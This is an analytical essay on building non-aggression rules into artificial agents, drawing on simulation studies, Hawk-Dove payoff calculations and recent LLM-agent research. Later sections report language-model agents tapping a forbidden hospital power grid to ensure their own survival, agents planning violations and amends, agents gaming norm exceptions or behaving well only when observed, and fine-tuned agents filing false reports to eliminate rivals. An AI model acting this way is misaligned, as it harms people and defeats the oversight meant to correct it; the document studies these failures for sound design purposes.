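The normative condition uses the finder-keeper norm. At the start of a match, each agent owned the food in the four cells around it, and its neighbours could tell whose food an eater was eating. Each food item lasted only a short time, so agents presumably came to own later items too. Conte and Castelfranchi ran 100 matches of 2,000 turns for each condition. *Normative reputation and the costs of compliance* (Castelfranchi, Conte and Paolucci, 1998) reports the following averages, where inequality is the standard deviation of strength among the agents at the end of a match.

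| Condition | Attacks per match | Mean strength | Inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 9,235 | 4,287 | 1,443 |
| Strategic | 4,634 | 4,727 | 1,775 |
| Normative | 3,018 | 5,585 | 604 |

The rule beat prudence on all three measures because prudence only stops a strategic agent from starting fights it would lose. A successful attack brings in 20 units and uses up 4, so the agent will rob every weaker eater it meets when it has no easier meal. The group gains nothing from the transfer and loses 8 units in the fight. The finder-keeper norm forbids many of these profitable attacks, and it protects weak owners as well as strong ones.

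Prudence also increases inequality. Strong agents take food from weak ones and become stronger, which leaves fewer agents able to attack them. The strategic agents were the most unequal of the three groups, even though they fought half as often as the blind ones.

Fighting explains only part of the difference in strength. Each attack used up 8 units. Averaged over 50 agents, strategic agents each lost about 740 units to fighting and normative agents about 480. This difference of 260 units is less than a third of the 858 units by which the normative agents were stronger. The rest probably came from uninterrupted meals. Strategic attackers usually won, so most of their attacks took food from an agent that was partway through eating, and no new food appeared until an agent finished eating the old food.

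The normative agents still made 3,018 attacks per match. None of these broke the rule, which allowed attacks on an agent eating food that belonged to nobody or to another agent. The experiment did not include a complete ban on attacking eaters, which would have saved each agent the remaining 480 units.

The ranking seems robust. Saam and Harrer rebuilt the simulation with agents that acted one after another instead of simultaneously. They counted 14,134 attacks in the blind condition, 5,798 in the strategic and 1,809 in the normative, which is the same order as in the original simulation, though the numbers differ a good deal. Staller and Petta also reproduced the original results with more complicated agents.

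These results, like those for Gallego's peaceful programs, show only that the rule is good for the group, because no agent could choose to break it.

### Possession as a convention

In the Hawk-Dove game, a rule about possession can hold without any outside enforcement. Suppose that one agent in each contest already holds the prize, that both can see which one it is, and that each agent is the owner half the time. The convention is that the owner fights and the intruder yields. With a prize of 4 and an injury cost of 10, an agent that meets a follower of this convention earns:

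| Strategy | As owner | As intruder | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner fights, intruder yields | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Hawk (always fights) | 4 | −3 | 0.5 |
| Dove (always yields) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Owner yields, intruder fights | 2 | −3 | −0.5 |

Followers of the convention earn 2 against each other, and every newcomer in the table earns less, so the convention is an evolutionarily stable strategy. Followers earn as much as a population of Doves would, and much more than the 1.2 that agents average without a convention. Unlike Doves, they also resist a lone Hawk, because owners fight back.

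The convention requires agents to agree on who the owner is. If both believe that they own the prize, they fight and earn −3 each on average. When this happens in a share e of contests, the average payoff is 2(1 − e) − 3e, or 2 − 5e. If e is above 16 per cent, agents do worse than with no convention. The convention therefore needs clear marks of ownership.

The other requirement is that the loss from an injury must exceed the value of the prize. If that loss drops to 2, a Hawk that attacks an owner earns 1 on average instead of −3. Over both roles it earns 2.5, which beats the followers' 2, and the convention breaks down. The finder-keeper world does not meet this requirement. Two agents with equal chances of winning would each expect 6 units of food from a fight, which is half of the 20 available minus 4 for fighting. Yielding earns nothing, so an agent does better by attacking an owner.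 As expected, rule-followers did worse than cheaters when researchers put the two together.

The reverse convention, under which owners yield and intruders take the prize, is just as stable. Its followers also earn 2 against each other and would beat any newcomer in the table. If agents choose between the two conventions by trial and error, these payoffs give them no reason to prefer the one that protects owners.

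Foley, Forber and colleagues (2018), in *Conflict and Convention in Dynamic Networks*, simulated how agents settle whether hosts or visitors yield. In each round, every agent visited another and the two played Hawk-Dove. Agents learned separately how to behave as hosts and as visitors, and became more likely to repeat actions that had brought high payoffs. When agents chose whom to visit at random, about half of the simulated populations settled on visitors yielding to hosts and about half on hosts yielding to visitors. When agents could also learn whom to visit, most populations settled on hosts yielding. Agents that happened to yield as hosts attracted more visitors, and those visitors learned to be aggressive when visiting. This pattern held in populations of 20 to 2,000 agents. Hosts yielding remained a common convention unless the payoffs strongly favoured hosts.

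*Convention and the Origins of Ownership* (2022), published in *Philosophy of Science*, builds on such results to argue that if ownership were only a convention, it should be less common than it appears to be. Ownership can be a true convention when the stakes are low, but it rarely evolves under those conditions. High stakes usually lead to ownership, but it is no longer a mere convention because the value of the resource favours it.

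A designer who wants agents to respect possession should therefore write that into the rule rather than wait for it to emerge. Respecting possession and yielding to newcomers are equally good conventions in the Hawk-Dove game only because the winner gets the prize at once. In the finder-keeper world a meal takes two turns, and with 50 agents on 100 cells an eater has about two neighbours on average. If eaters had to yield to every newcomer, few would finish a meal.

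### Protecting unequal holdings

A rule that protects possessions also protects differences in wealth. Saam and Harrer examined this by adding inheritance and unequal food supplies to the finder-keeper simulation. Every agent still started with a strength of 40, so the inequality arose during the run.

In the inheritance experiments, agents could pair with a neighbour once every 100 turns. The parents died, and two children took their places and divided the parents' combined strength. The split was equal in one version and 90 to 10 per cent in the other.

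In the food experiments, an item that appeared in an agent's cell was worth more if the agent was strong. The bonus was the agent's strength above 40 multiplied by a fixed factor. Saam and Harrer set this factor at 0.2 in one version and 10 in another, and limited how fast agents could eat in both. In a third version, they set it at 0.0375 and removed the limit.

The table gives inequality for each version. The first number is the standard deviation that Saam and Harrer report, and the number in brackets is that figure divided by the population's mean strength.

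| Version | Blind | Strategic | Normative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal inheritance | 202 (0.04) | 244 (0.04) | 77 (0.01) |
| 90/10 inheritance | 7,662 (1.58) | 9,304 (1.56) | 11,392 (1.54) |
| Food bonus 0.2 | 4,832 (0.90) | 6,070 (0.78) | 2,275 (0.27) |
| Food bonus 10 | 7,651 (1.15) | 8,453 (0.96) | 7,879 (0.87) |
| Food bonus 0.0375, no eating limit | 192,707 (0.78) | 224,561 (0.80) | 331,122 (0.39) |

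Saam and Harrer conclude that the finder-keeper norm reduces inequality in equal societies and increases it in most unequal ones. They link this to Karl Marx's view that norms serve the interests of the ruling class. By their measure, the norm led to more inequality than blind aggression in three of the four unequal versions, and to the most inequality in two. They advise caution about the last row because its values are extreme.

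The figures in brackets, which show inequality relative to mean strength, suggest a different conclusion. Agents that follow the norm waste less strength on fighting and end up stronger on average, and a stronger population can have larger gaps between its members without being more unequal in proportion. Relative to the mean, the norm never produced the most inequality, and in the last row it produced about half as much as the other two strategies. Under 90/10 inheritance the three strategies are almost equal, so inequality there came from the inheritance rule and had little to do with the norm.

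Absolute gaps still matter in a world where the stronger agent wins every fight. But allowing poor agents to rob rich ones would not close those gaps, because the poor would lose. A designer worried about inequality would do better to change how agents acquire and pass on holdings. When children inherited equally, the same norm gave the least inequality on either measure. If the designer can't change those arrangements, a narrower rule that protects agents but not everything they own may be easier to defend.

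### Exceptions, and agents that break the rule

A rule without an exception for self-defence would undo the possession convention, under which intruders yield because owners will fight. Owners who may not fight become Doves and have no protection against attackers.

The designer then has to decide when defence ends. The finder-keeper norm lets owners recover stolen food, because it doesn't protect a thief who is eating someone else's meal. This can lead to a lot of fighting. In another model, Saam and Harrer put norm-followers among strategic robbers and let the value of food grow with an agent's "power". The norm-followers made 3,858 attacks per match and the robbers 3,793. Saam and Harrer attribute the norm-followers' attacks partly to their attempts to recover large food items they had owned.

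Need is another possible exception. Staller and Petta built agents that could break the finder-keeper norm when they were hungry enough. The program calculates how far an agent's strength has fallen below a target, subtracts a fixed weight for the norm, and rules out the attack if the result is negative. With a target of 100 and a weight of 50, an agent at strength 70 would leave an owner alone, while one at strength 20 might attack. The exception seems humane, but it weakens the rule when food is scarce, which is also when agents gain most from attacking.

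The rule also needs an exception for punishment that damages the offender. An agent that punishes at a loss does not commit aggression in the sense used here, because it expects no advantage. But designers who reward punishers can make punishment hard to distinguish from aggression. In Saam and Harrer's model with power, the punisher lost 4 units, the attacker lost 6, and the punisher's power rose by 1. Each point of power added 1 unit to the value of each food item the agent ate, so the punisher recovered its loss after four items. Agents that can profit from punishing have a reason to look for offenders, and perhaps to invent them. Saam and Harrer acknowledge that their treatment of power is incomplete, because agents could gain power but never used it up.

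Finally, the rule must specify whether agents that break it remain under its protection. In one version of the simulation by Castelfranchi and colleagues, norm-followers respected the possessions only of agents they knew to be norm-followers. Saam and Harrer object that this was not really a sanction, because the cheaters had never been subject to the norm and so couldn't violate it. The agents breaking the norm, they argue, were the norm-followers who attacked the cheaters.

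Wording the norm as "do not attack an owner who keeps this rule" would answer this objection, because an agent that robs a cheater would not be breaking it. The cheater then loses the advantage of being left alone by the agents it robs. But mistakes do more harm under this wording. If A mistakes B for a cheater and attacks, B and any witnesses may conclude that A is the cheater and attack it, so two agents that both meant to keep the rule end up fighting. The rule also needs a provision for newcomers with no record. Protecting them until they attack lets each commit one robbery before it loses protection, but leaving them unprotected gives them no reason to be peaceful.

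A permanent loss of protection has a similar flaw, because an outlaw gains nothing by reforming. A designer can avoid this by removing protection only from the stolen goods, or by restoring the outlaw's protection after a fixed number of turns without an attack. Both versions require agents to record who attacked whom, whereas a rule that protects everyone equally can work among agents with no memory.

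## Building the rule into the agents

Once the rule is worded, the designer can build it into the agents by removing the forbidden action, blocking it when an agent tries it, making it less rewarding, training a language model to avoid it, or writing the rule into the model's instructions.

Conte and Castelfranchi, who ran the finder-keeper simulation, classified such designs by how the program represents the norm. Saam and Harrer summarise the classification, part of which appears here:

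| The norm is a | What the agent can do | Reliability | Can it change while the agent runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint | Only what the norm allows | High | No |
| Goal | Give up the norm for a more urgent goal | Low | Only in part |
| Obligation | Break the norm, at a higher cost than giving up an ordinary goal | Average | Yes |

An obligation differs from a goal in that the agent stores it as a norm and can reason about it. Conte and Castelfranchi expected agents with obligations to take an interest in whether others comply. They thought such agents would be more useful than simpler ones, but could not test this in the 1990s. In their own simulation, the finder-keeper norm was a constraint.

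### Removing or blocking attacks

If a delivery robot's software has no command for pressing another robot's power switch, the robot will never press one, however low its battery. This guarantee needs no training, but it covers only that command. The robot may need an arm to plug in its charger, and it can still use that arm to pull out a rival's plug. Removing the command also prevents any exception to the rule, such as switching off an attacker in self-defence or a neighbour that has caught fire.

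A more selective option is a filter, a program that checks each action the agent chooses and blocks those the rule forbids in the current situation. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) describes an existing design called Jiminy, which uses the arguments of several stakeholders, such as the user, the manufacturer and the police, to work out what an agent may do. Alcaraz notes that reasoning from explicit rules often works poorly in large, uncertain environments where the consequences of an action are unclear. A filter therefore suits a ban on direct attacks better than a ban on foreseeable harm.

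With a language model, a designer can apply the filter by setting the probability of every output to zero except the names of permitted actions. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, decided against this when they trained a model, because restricting outputs during training may "hide" undesirable behaviour. A model that would attack without the filter then gives the same answers as one that would not, until someone removes the filter. A designer who uses a filter should at least record what it blocks.

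### A penalty in the reward

A designer can also leave the attack available and subtract a penalty L from the agent's reward each time it attacks. In the Hawk-Dove game with a prize of 4 and an injury cost of 10, the agent choosing the row now receives:

| | Other attacks | Other yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack** | −3 − L | 4 − L |
| **Yield** | 0 | 2 |

If a share p of the population attacks, attacking earns 4 − 7p − L on average and yielding earns 2 − 2p. The two are equal when p = (2 − L)/5, or (V − 2L)/C in general. The share of attackers is therefore 40 per cent without a penalty, 20 per cent when L is 1, and zero when L is 2. When L is 2, a lone attacker among yielders earns 4 − 2 = 2, the same as they do. Yielding is still evolutionarily stable, because an attacker does worse than a yielder when matched with another attacker.

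Full peace requires a penalty of V/2, because that is what an agent gains by robbing a yielder instead of sharing with it. The severity of injuries doesn't affect this threshold, so softer bumpers would not force the designer to raise the penalty. A more valuable prize would, because agents will attack despite the penalty if the prize is large enough. If the prize rises to 8 while L stays at 2, the share of attackers is (8 − 4)/10, which is 40 per cent again.

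The program that applies the penalty must also recognise attacks. If it misses half of them, the average penalty is only L/2, so L has to be 4 to deter attacks. If it never recognises a form of attack, such as blocking the charging bay, no penalty will deter it. If the program sometimes mistakes a harmless bump for an attack, a very large penalty may also teach the robots to stay away from the charging point altogether.

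A penalty also does not prevent attacks during training, because an agent that learns by trial and error has to attack before it can learn that attacking is penalised. Alcaraz adds that training with penalties does not guarantee exactly what the agent learns. It might learn not to attack in view of the sensor, rather than not to attack at all.

### Putting the rule ahead of the reward

One way to stop agents from accepting a penalty to get a reward is to keep the rule separate from the reward. Alcaraz describes a design by Emery Neufeld in which a reinforcement learner gives compliance priority over its reward. Suppose the agent keeps two estimates for each action, one for the violations it will lead to and one for the reward it will bring. It picks the action with the fewest expected violations and uses the reward only to break ties. Such an agent will yield at the charging point whether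 the reward at stake is 4 or 400, provided its estimate of violations is accurate. But if every useful action carries a tiny risk of violation, the agent may do nothing useful. The designer can allow for this by treating nearly equal risks as ties.

Alcaraz's own system, π-NoCCHIO, combines a reinforcement learner with advisor programs that determine whether a norm applies. The advisors use a network of arguments in which one argument can defeat another. For example, "the robot is on fire" might defeat the rule "do not switch off another robot", but "the smoke sensor is broken" might defeat "the robot is on fire". An observer can then trace why the system judged an act to be a violation. Since writing such networks by hand is laborious, Alcaraz also developed an algorithm that extracts the arguments from data. Alcaraz tested π-NoCCHIO in small simulated taxi worlds, tracking both reward and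 violations during training.

The thesis also identifies the problem of "norm avoidance", in which an agent games the norms instead of keeping to their purpose. In Alcaraz's tests, an agent may be able to reach a state where an exception overrides the norm blocking its goal. The tests vary whether the agent or something outside it triggers the exception, and whether there is a fully compliant route to the goal.

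An agent can exploit a self-defence exception in a non-aggression norm by provoking an attack. A robot could block a rival's path until the rival pushes it, and then switch the rival off. The filter would allow this as self-defence, and no penalty would apply. The designer can withhold the exception from agents that provoked the attack, but the program would then have to judge what caused the attack as well as the act itself.

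### Agents that weigh the rule against hunger

Staller and Petta measured the effect of letting agents break the finder-keeper norm when hunger outweighs it. An agent's hunger was the gap between its strength and a target of 8,000, far more than it could reach in a match of 2,000 turns. An agent with a norm weight of 6,000 therefore began to respect owners only once its strength passed 2,000.

The researchers raised the weight from 0 to 8,000 in steps of 1,000. These are some of the averages over 100 matches, with inequality again measured by the standard deviation of strength:

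| Norm weight | Strength at which agents start to comply | Attacks per match | Mean strength | Inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,000 | 9,308 | 4,020 | 1,722 |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 9,199 | 4,059 | 1,680 |
| 4,000 | 4,000 | 8,431 | 4,290 | 1,571 |
| 6,000 | 2,000 | 5,070 | 5,018 | 1,467 |
| 7,000 | 1,000 | 3,289 | 5,408 | 1,413 |
| 8,000 | 0 | 1,482 | 5,955 | 418 |

A quarter of the full weight had almost no effect, and half prevented less than a tenth of the attacks, because most agents spent most of the match too weak for the norm to bind them. With a weight of 6,000, the average agent reached a strength of 2,000 after about 1,000 turns. Until then, agents attacked at nearly the rate of a population without the norm, about 4.7 times per turn, and afterwards at roughly the rate of a fully compliant population, about 0.7 times per turn.

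Inequality hardly fell until the weight reached 8,000. Staller and Petta explain that the early part of a match, before the norm takes effect, creates gaps in strength that the norm then does little to close, so agents that robbed others early keep much of their advantage.

The exception also does little to help hungry agents, because the weakest agents were the most likely to break the norm and the least likely to win a fight. Giving food to agents in need would help them more. At a weight of 8,000, no amount of hunger can outweigh the norm, so the obligation works exactly like a constraint.

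### Training on moral rewards

A designer can put a norm into the reward by penalizing attacks or by rewarding good outcomes. Rewarding outcomes might make a list of forbidden acts unnecessary, but a reward that produces peace in one game may permit robbery in another.

Tennant and colleagues first defined moral rewards for simple reinforcement learners and then applied them to a language model. They had Gemma2-2b-it, a small open model with about two billion parameters, play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player got 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected, while a lone defector got 4 and its partner 0. In the prompt, they gave the model these payoffs and the players' previous moves, and asked for the action that would bring the highest score. They called the actions "action1" and "action2" so that the model could not simply recall what people have written about the Prisoner's Dilemma.

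The model played against another learning model or against tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the opponent's last move. After each batch of games, the researchers adjusted the model towards choices that had earned more reward. They compared four rewards:

- **Game:** the model's own points.
- **Deontological:** a penalty for defecting against an opponent that cooperated last time, and zero otherwise.
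- **Utilitarian:** the two players' points added together.
- **Game and deontological:** the model's own points minus the same penalty.

Tennant and colleagues report that the models learned the moral strategies, and that moral rewards could also make a model abandon a selfish strategy it had learned earlier. Some of the strategies carried over to several games not used in training.

The deontological reward is the closest to a non-aggression norm. It penalizes a model only for defecting against an opponent that cooperated on its last move, much like the rule "do not attack an owner who keeps this rule". Defecting earns 1 point more than cooperating whatever the opponent does, so when the model's own points also count, a penalty above 1 removes the immediate gain from defecting against such an opponent. But once both players have defected, the penalty no longer applies and gives them no reason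 to cooperate again. Under the deontological reward alone, a model that keeps defecting against tit-for-tat is penalized only twice. The opponent still cooperates during the model's first defection, so the second is penalized too. After that the opponent also defects, and the model can keep defecting without penalty.

The utilitarian reward does give them a reason to make peace, because cooperating always raises the total by 2 points in this game. But in the Hawk-Dove game, robbing a yielder and sharing with it both bring a total of 4. A model with a utilitarian reward would avoid fights but have no reason to leave a yielding agent alone. If the prize were worth slightly more to the robber than to the victim, robbery would even earn a higher reward than sharing. The designer therefore can't assume that a reward that leads to peace in the Prisoner's Dilemma will do so in other games.

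Tennant and colleagues tested transfer on games that, like the original, are small tables of payoffs. In general, such tests also need new names for the actions, because a model that has only learned to answer "action1" will look peaceful in every game where "action1" is the peaceful choice. Learning to choose from a table is also very different from recognising that blocking a charging bay is an attack.

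*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) uses examples instead of trial and error. The researchers calculated what a selfish agent and a moral agent would do in a Prisoner's Dilemma where one player moves after the other, and trained GPT-4o to reproduce those choices. Their moral agent, *homo moralis*, comes from behavioural economics and gives a weight k to the payoff it would get if everyone acted as it does, and the remaining weight to its actual payoff.

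In a peaceful Hawk-Dove population, attacking is then worth 4(1 − k) − 3k, or 4 − 7k, to such an agent, while yielding is worth 2. The agent holds back if k is above 2/7, or about 0.29. If the prize and the loss from injury both double, the same k still keeps the agent from attacking, whereas a fixed penalty would have to double. This is an advantage when the designer doesn't know how large the stakes will be.

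Agents can also be rewarded for fairness. In *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025) built agents called RAWL-E, based on the philosopher John Rawls's principle that a society should give priority to its worst-off members. Four agents gathered berries on a grid and could eat them or throw them to each other. A RAWL-E agent received an extra reward of 0.4 when its action improved the position of the worst-off agent, and lost 0.4 when it could have done so but didn't. The researchers lowered the RAWL-E agents' other rewards to compensate, and compared these agents with ordinary learning agents. Both kinds received 0.5 for throwing a berry to another agent.

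In one version of the world, each agent could pick berries only in its own allotment, and some allotments grew more than others. Well-being measured how long an agent could survive on its health and its stored berries. The averages over 2,000 runs were:

| | Ordinary agents | RAWL-E agents |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being of the worst-off agent | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| Total well-being | 51.50 | 59.80 |
| Inequality of well-being (0 is equal, 1 is most unequal) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
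| Length of run, out of 50 steps | 47.36 | 48.19 |

The RAWL-E agents learned norms of helping. In one such norm, a healthy agent with berries to spare throws a berry to a neighbour in poor condition. The worst-off agent fared much better, although runs lasted barely longer and the increase in berries eaten was not statistically significant.

This experiment contained no attacks, so it doesn't show that the reward would prevent them. The reward would even encourage some attacks. If the poorest agent has a well-being of 2 and takes 4 from an agent with 10, both end up with 6. If no other agent is below 6, the minimum rises from 2 to 6 and the robber earns the bonus. A fairness reward therefore can't replace a non-aggression norm, though the two can be used together.

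### Writing the rule into the prompt

The easiest way to install a rule is to put it in the prompt. The designer can change it in seconds and write exceptions in ordinary language. It resembles one of Conte and Castelfranchi's obligations, because the model can read the rule and reason about it, but nothing ensures that the model loses anything by breaking it. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) placed language-model agents in repeated games where moral norms conflicted with self-interest. Even when the instructions made the moral context explicit, the agents often failed to act on it, particularly when doing so would lower their own payoffs.

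*Survival at Any Cost?* reports a larger test, in which the victims are humans instead of other agents. Four copies of the same model had to survive for 13 turns, and each lost one unit of power per turn. They could draw from a shared battery, give each other power, or tap a city grid that supplied hospitals and homes. Tapping the grid yielded 10 units. The prompt described this as forbidden, directly harmful to humans, and "a major ethical violation". It also made survival the agents' primary goal.

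The researchers tested 11 models at three supply levels. When supplies were scarce, each agent started with 10 units, needed 12.5 to survive, and could make up the difference by taking 2.5 of the 10 units in the battery. With medium or high supplies, the agents had enough from the start. Claude-3.5-Haiku and Gemini-Flash-1.5-8B almost never tapped the grid at any level. Qwen-2.5-72B tapped it 19.7 times per run when supplies were high and 31.3 times when they were scarce. The same prohibition stopped some models almost completely and others hardly at all, even when they had no need to break it. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so a designer would have to repeat the test with newer ones.

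The researchers then tried to improve two of the worst offenders with an Ethical Self-Regulation System. The program keeps a "guilt" score for each agent, which rises by 10 after the agent taps the grid and falls by 1 each turn. While the score is high, the program adds a sentence to the agent's prompt saying that it feels guilty and has an impulse to put things right. A "satisfaction" score works similarly after agents share power or meet. A further version also stores a written memory of each violation. The system changes only the prompt and does not retrain the model.

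For comparison, the researchers gave other agents similar sentences about guilt and satisfaction at the start. The table shows the percentage of turns in which an agent tapped the grid.

| Model and supplies | Prohibition only | Guilt described at the start | Guilt after violations | Guilt after violations, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.0-Flash, scarce | 69 | 16 | 16 | 11 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash, medium | 65 | 14 | 13 | 9 |
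| Gemini-2.0-Flash, high | 47 | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B, scarce | 60 | 40 | 13 | 8 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B, medium | 53 | 11 | 11 | 3 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B, high | 37 | 3 | 7 | 2 |

The paper concludes that describing guilt in advance is far less effective than giving feedback after the act. Its figures support this only for Qwen under scarcity. In the other five cases, the advance description did about as well as feedback without memory, or better. For Gemini with high supplies, the advance description led to 2.7 violations per run, compared with 4.8 with feedback, a difference unlikely to be due to chance even with only ten runs of each. Feedback with memory did best in five of the six cases, so the written record of past violations may matter more than the timing of the guilt.

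According to the paper, Qwen's result arose because agents that had read about guilt in advance sometimes planned to tap the grid and make amends later. They accepted guilt as a consequence of tapping the grid, as a reinforcement learner may accept a penalty to get a larger reward.

Feedback after the act can't prevent an agent's first violation. When the four Qwen agents had memory and supplies were scarce, they tapped the grid 3.9 times per run in total, or about once each, and one tap gave an agent enough power to last until the end. The feedback seems to have stopped the agents from taking power they didn't need, but not from committing the violation that secured their survival. Like Staller and Petta's hungry agents, they followed the rule once their need was met.

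### When only some agents carry the rule

All these methods change only the agents the designer controls. Suppose that some robots in the Hawk-Dove population carry a rule to always yield, and that the others adjust their behaviour towards whichever action works better for them. If half the population carries the rule and the rest still attack 40 per cent of the time, the total share of attackers drops to 20 per cent. But attacking now works better than yielding, so the rest attack more often, until they attack 80 per cent of the time and the total is back at 40 per cent.

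| Carry the rule | How often the rest attack | Total share attacking | Carrier earns | Non-carrier earns | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 40% | – | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 30% | 57% | 40% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 80% | 40% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 60% | 100% | 40% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 80% | 100% | 20% | 1.6 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 100% | 10% | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.95 |

The rule makes no lasting difference to the total share of attackers or to the average payoff until 60 per cent of the robots have it. A designer who measures attacks soon after installing it may see an improvement that fades as the other robots begin to attack more often. Above 60 per cent, the others already attack every time, so each additional robot with the rule reduces the total share of attackers.

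This calculation assumes that attackers can't tell who carries the rule. If carriers are recognisable and make up half the population, the others can rob them every time and attack one another at the usual rate of 40 per cent. Carriers then earn 1 on average and the others 2.6. The overall average rises to 1.8 because fewer meetings end in a fight, but the carriers are worse off than they were before anyone had the rule. Saam and Harrer make the same point about the mixed populations that Castelfranchi and colleagues simulated, where all the losses from a norm sometimes fell on the agents that followed it while other agents benefited.

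Partial adoption works better in some other games. *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a survey, cites an experiment by Alexander Peysakhovich and Adam Lerer in which giving weight to the partner's reward helped two learning agents reach a good outcome, even when only one of them gave it weight. Their games were Stag Hunts, where the best reply to a cooperative partner is to cooperate, whereas in the Hawk-Dove game the best reply to a peaceful partner is to attack.

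High adoption is also hard to maintain if owners can choose their robots' programs. When 80 per cent of robots carry the rule, an owner who removes it from a robot raises that robot's earnings from 1.6 to almost 2.6. If owners copy whichever programs earn the most, the share of robots carrying the rule falls back to 60 per cent, where every robot earns 1.2.

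## Punishing attackers, and who bears the cost

A built-in rule restrains only the agents that have it, and in the Hawk-Dove game other agents can earn more by robbing them. Sanctions affect those other agents too, because they lower the payoff from attacking no matter who wrote the attacker's program. But someone has to notice the attack and impose the sanction, usually at a loss to themselves, and an agent with the power to punish may use it on the wrong target.

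### How large the sanction must be

In a peaceful Hawk-Dove population, two agents share the prize and get V/2 each, while a lone attacker takes all of V. Suppose that others fine an attacker an amount F with probability q, and mistakenly fine a peaceful agent the same amount with probability f. The average payoffs per contest are then:

- attacking: V − qF
- holding back: V/2 − fF

Peace is stable when holding back earns more, which gives the condition:

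(q − f)F > V/2

With V = 4, an attacker gains 2 by robbing instead of sharing. If others catch one attacker in four and make no mistakes, the fine must exceed 8 to deter attacks, because 0.25 × 8 = 2. If they also fine 5 per cent of peaceful agents, it must exceed 10. Mistakes weaken the deterrent because an agent that risks a fine either way has less reason to hold back. If peaceful agents are fined as often as attackers, no fine is large enough.

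Mistaken fines also directly reduce what peaceful agents earn. With a fine of 10 and f at 5 per cent, each loses 0.5 per contest and earns 1.5 instead of 2. If f rises to about 7 per cent, the smallest fine that works is about 11, and peaceful agents earn only 1.2, which is what they would average with no norm. This assumes that fines are lost and not shared out. Better evidence helps more than bigger fines. If others catch half of all attackers and still fine 5 per cent of peaceful agents, a fine of 4.5 is enough, and each peaceful agent loses only about 0.2 to mistakes.

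The fine also can't exceed what the attacker has. A robot with 5 units of charge can't lose 10, so q must exceed f by at least 40 percentage points to deter it.

### When attackers use the punishment system

This calculation treats q and f as fixed. If punishment depends on agents reporting each other, an attacker can raise f by accusing peaceful rivals. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) tests how often language-model agents do this and how to limit the damage.

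Their agents competed in three simulated environments. In the first, they wrote social media posts to win votes from simulated users, under norms adapted from Meta's advertising rules. In the second, pairs of chatbots answered the same request and simulated users chose between them. In the third, agents fished in a shared lake where the stock grew back unless they took too much. Any agent could report another for breaking the norms, and an agent removed after a report earned nothing for the rest of the run. The environments had no weapons, but an agent could harm a rival and benefit from it by filing a false report.

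Each run lasted 15 rounds, and half the agents in it were bad. The researchers made some of them by fine-tuning the model Qwen3-Next-80B on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three environments. They made others with prompts, which ranged from telling the agent to win at all costs to explicitly telling it to misuse the reports.

The simplest mechanism, Naive, removed every agent that was reported. The fine-tuned agents learned to make false reports without being trained or told to, and in the social media and chatbot environments the mechanism removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. In the lake environment, the same agents' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt explain that a rival's overfishing harms everyone who shares the lake, so even a selfish agent gains by reporting real offenders, whereas marketers gain from the removal of any competitor. But when agents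 were prompted to win at all costs, their false reports removed most of the lake's agents within three rounds.

The researchers then compared four ways of checking reports. In Checked, a small language model examines the target's recent actions and removes the target only if it finds a clear violation. A rejected report carries no penalty, so the reporter can try again in the next round. Backfire prevents this by removing the reporter when the check rejects its report, but it punishes an honest mistake as harshly as repeated lying.

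RepVote gives each agent a reputation based on how many of its reports the checks have upheld or rejected:

reputation = (2 + upheld) / (3 + upheld + rejected)

Every agent starts with a reputation of 2/3. When an agent reports a rival, the program adds the reporter's reputation to the rival's suspicion score, and it runs a check once that score reaches 2/3. A single report from a newcomer therefore triggers a check, while a report from a known liar is not enough by itself. After the check, the program updates the reputation of every agent that reported the rival and resets the score.

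A liar can protect its reputation under RepVote by mixing in some accurate reports. The last mechanism, EscRepVote, prevents this by making each rejected report count more than the one before:

reputation = (2 + upheld) / (3 + upheld + k × (1 + 2 + … + rejected))

The table shows what happens to an agent that lies half the time, with k = 3.

| Upheld | Rejected | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|
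| 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.51 | 0.03 |

Ye and Steinhardt scored each mechanism on how well it removed violators while sparing agents that kept the norms. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random, and higher is better. These are the scores with fine-tuned bad agents and with agents explicitly told to abuse the reports:

| Mechanism | Social media, fine-tuned | Chatbots, fine-tuned | Fishing, fine-tuned | Social media, told to abuse | Chatbots, told to abuse | Fishing, told to abuse |
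|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.34 | 1.36 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 3.00 | 6.83 | 2.45 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.63 | 1.62 | 1.56 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.94 | 1.83 | 2.23 |

Backfire did best against agents told to abuse the reports, because each lie gave it a chance to remove a liar. But it did worse than random against the fine-tuned chatbots. EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of environment and bad agent, and its lowest score was 1.77. It also needed less checking than Checked in 8 of the 12. Ye and Steinhardt recommend EscRepVote to designers who don't know what kind of adversary to expect.

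EscRepVote doesn't fully enforce non-aggression, though. A false report is an attack, but an agent that makes one loses only its influence and stays in the game until other agents report it. A designer could fix this by removing agents after several of their reports are rejected, which would punish habitual liars but spare agents that made one mistake.

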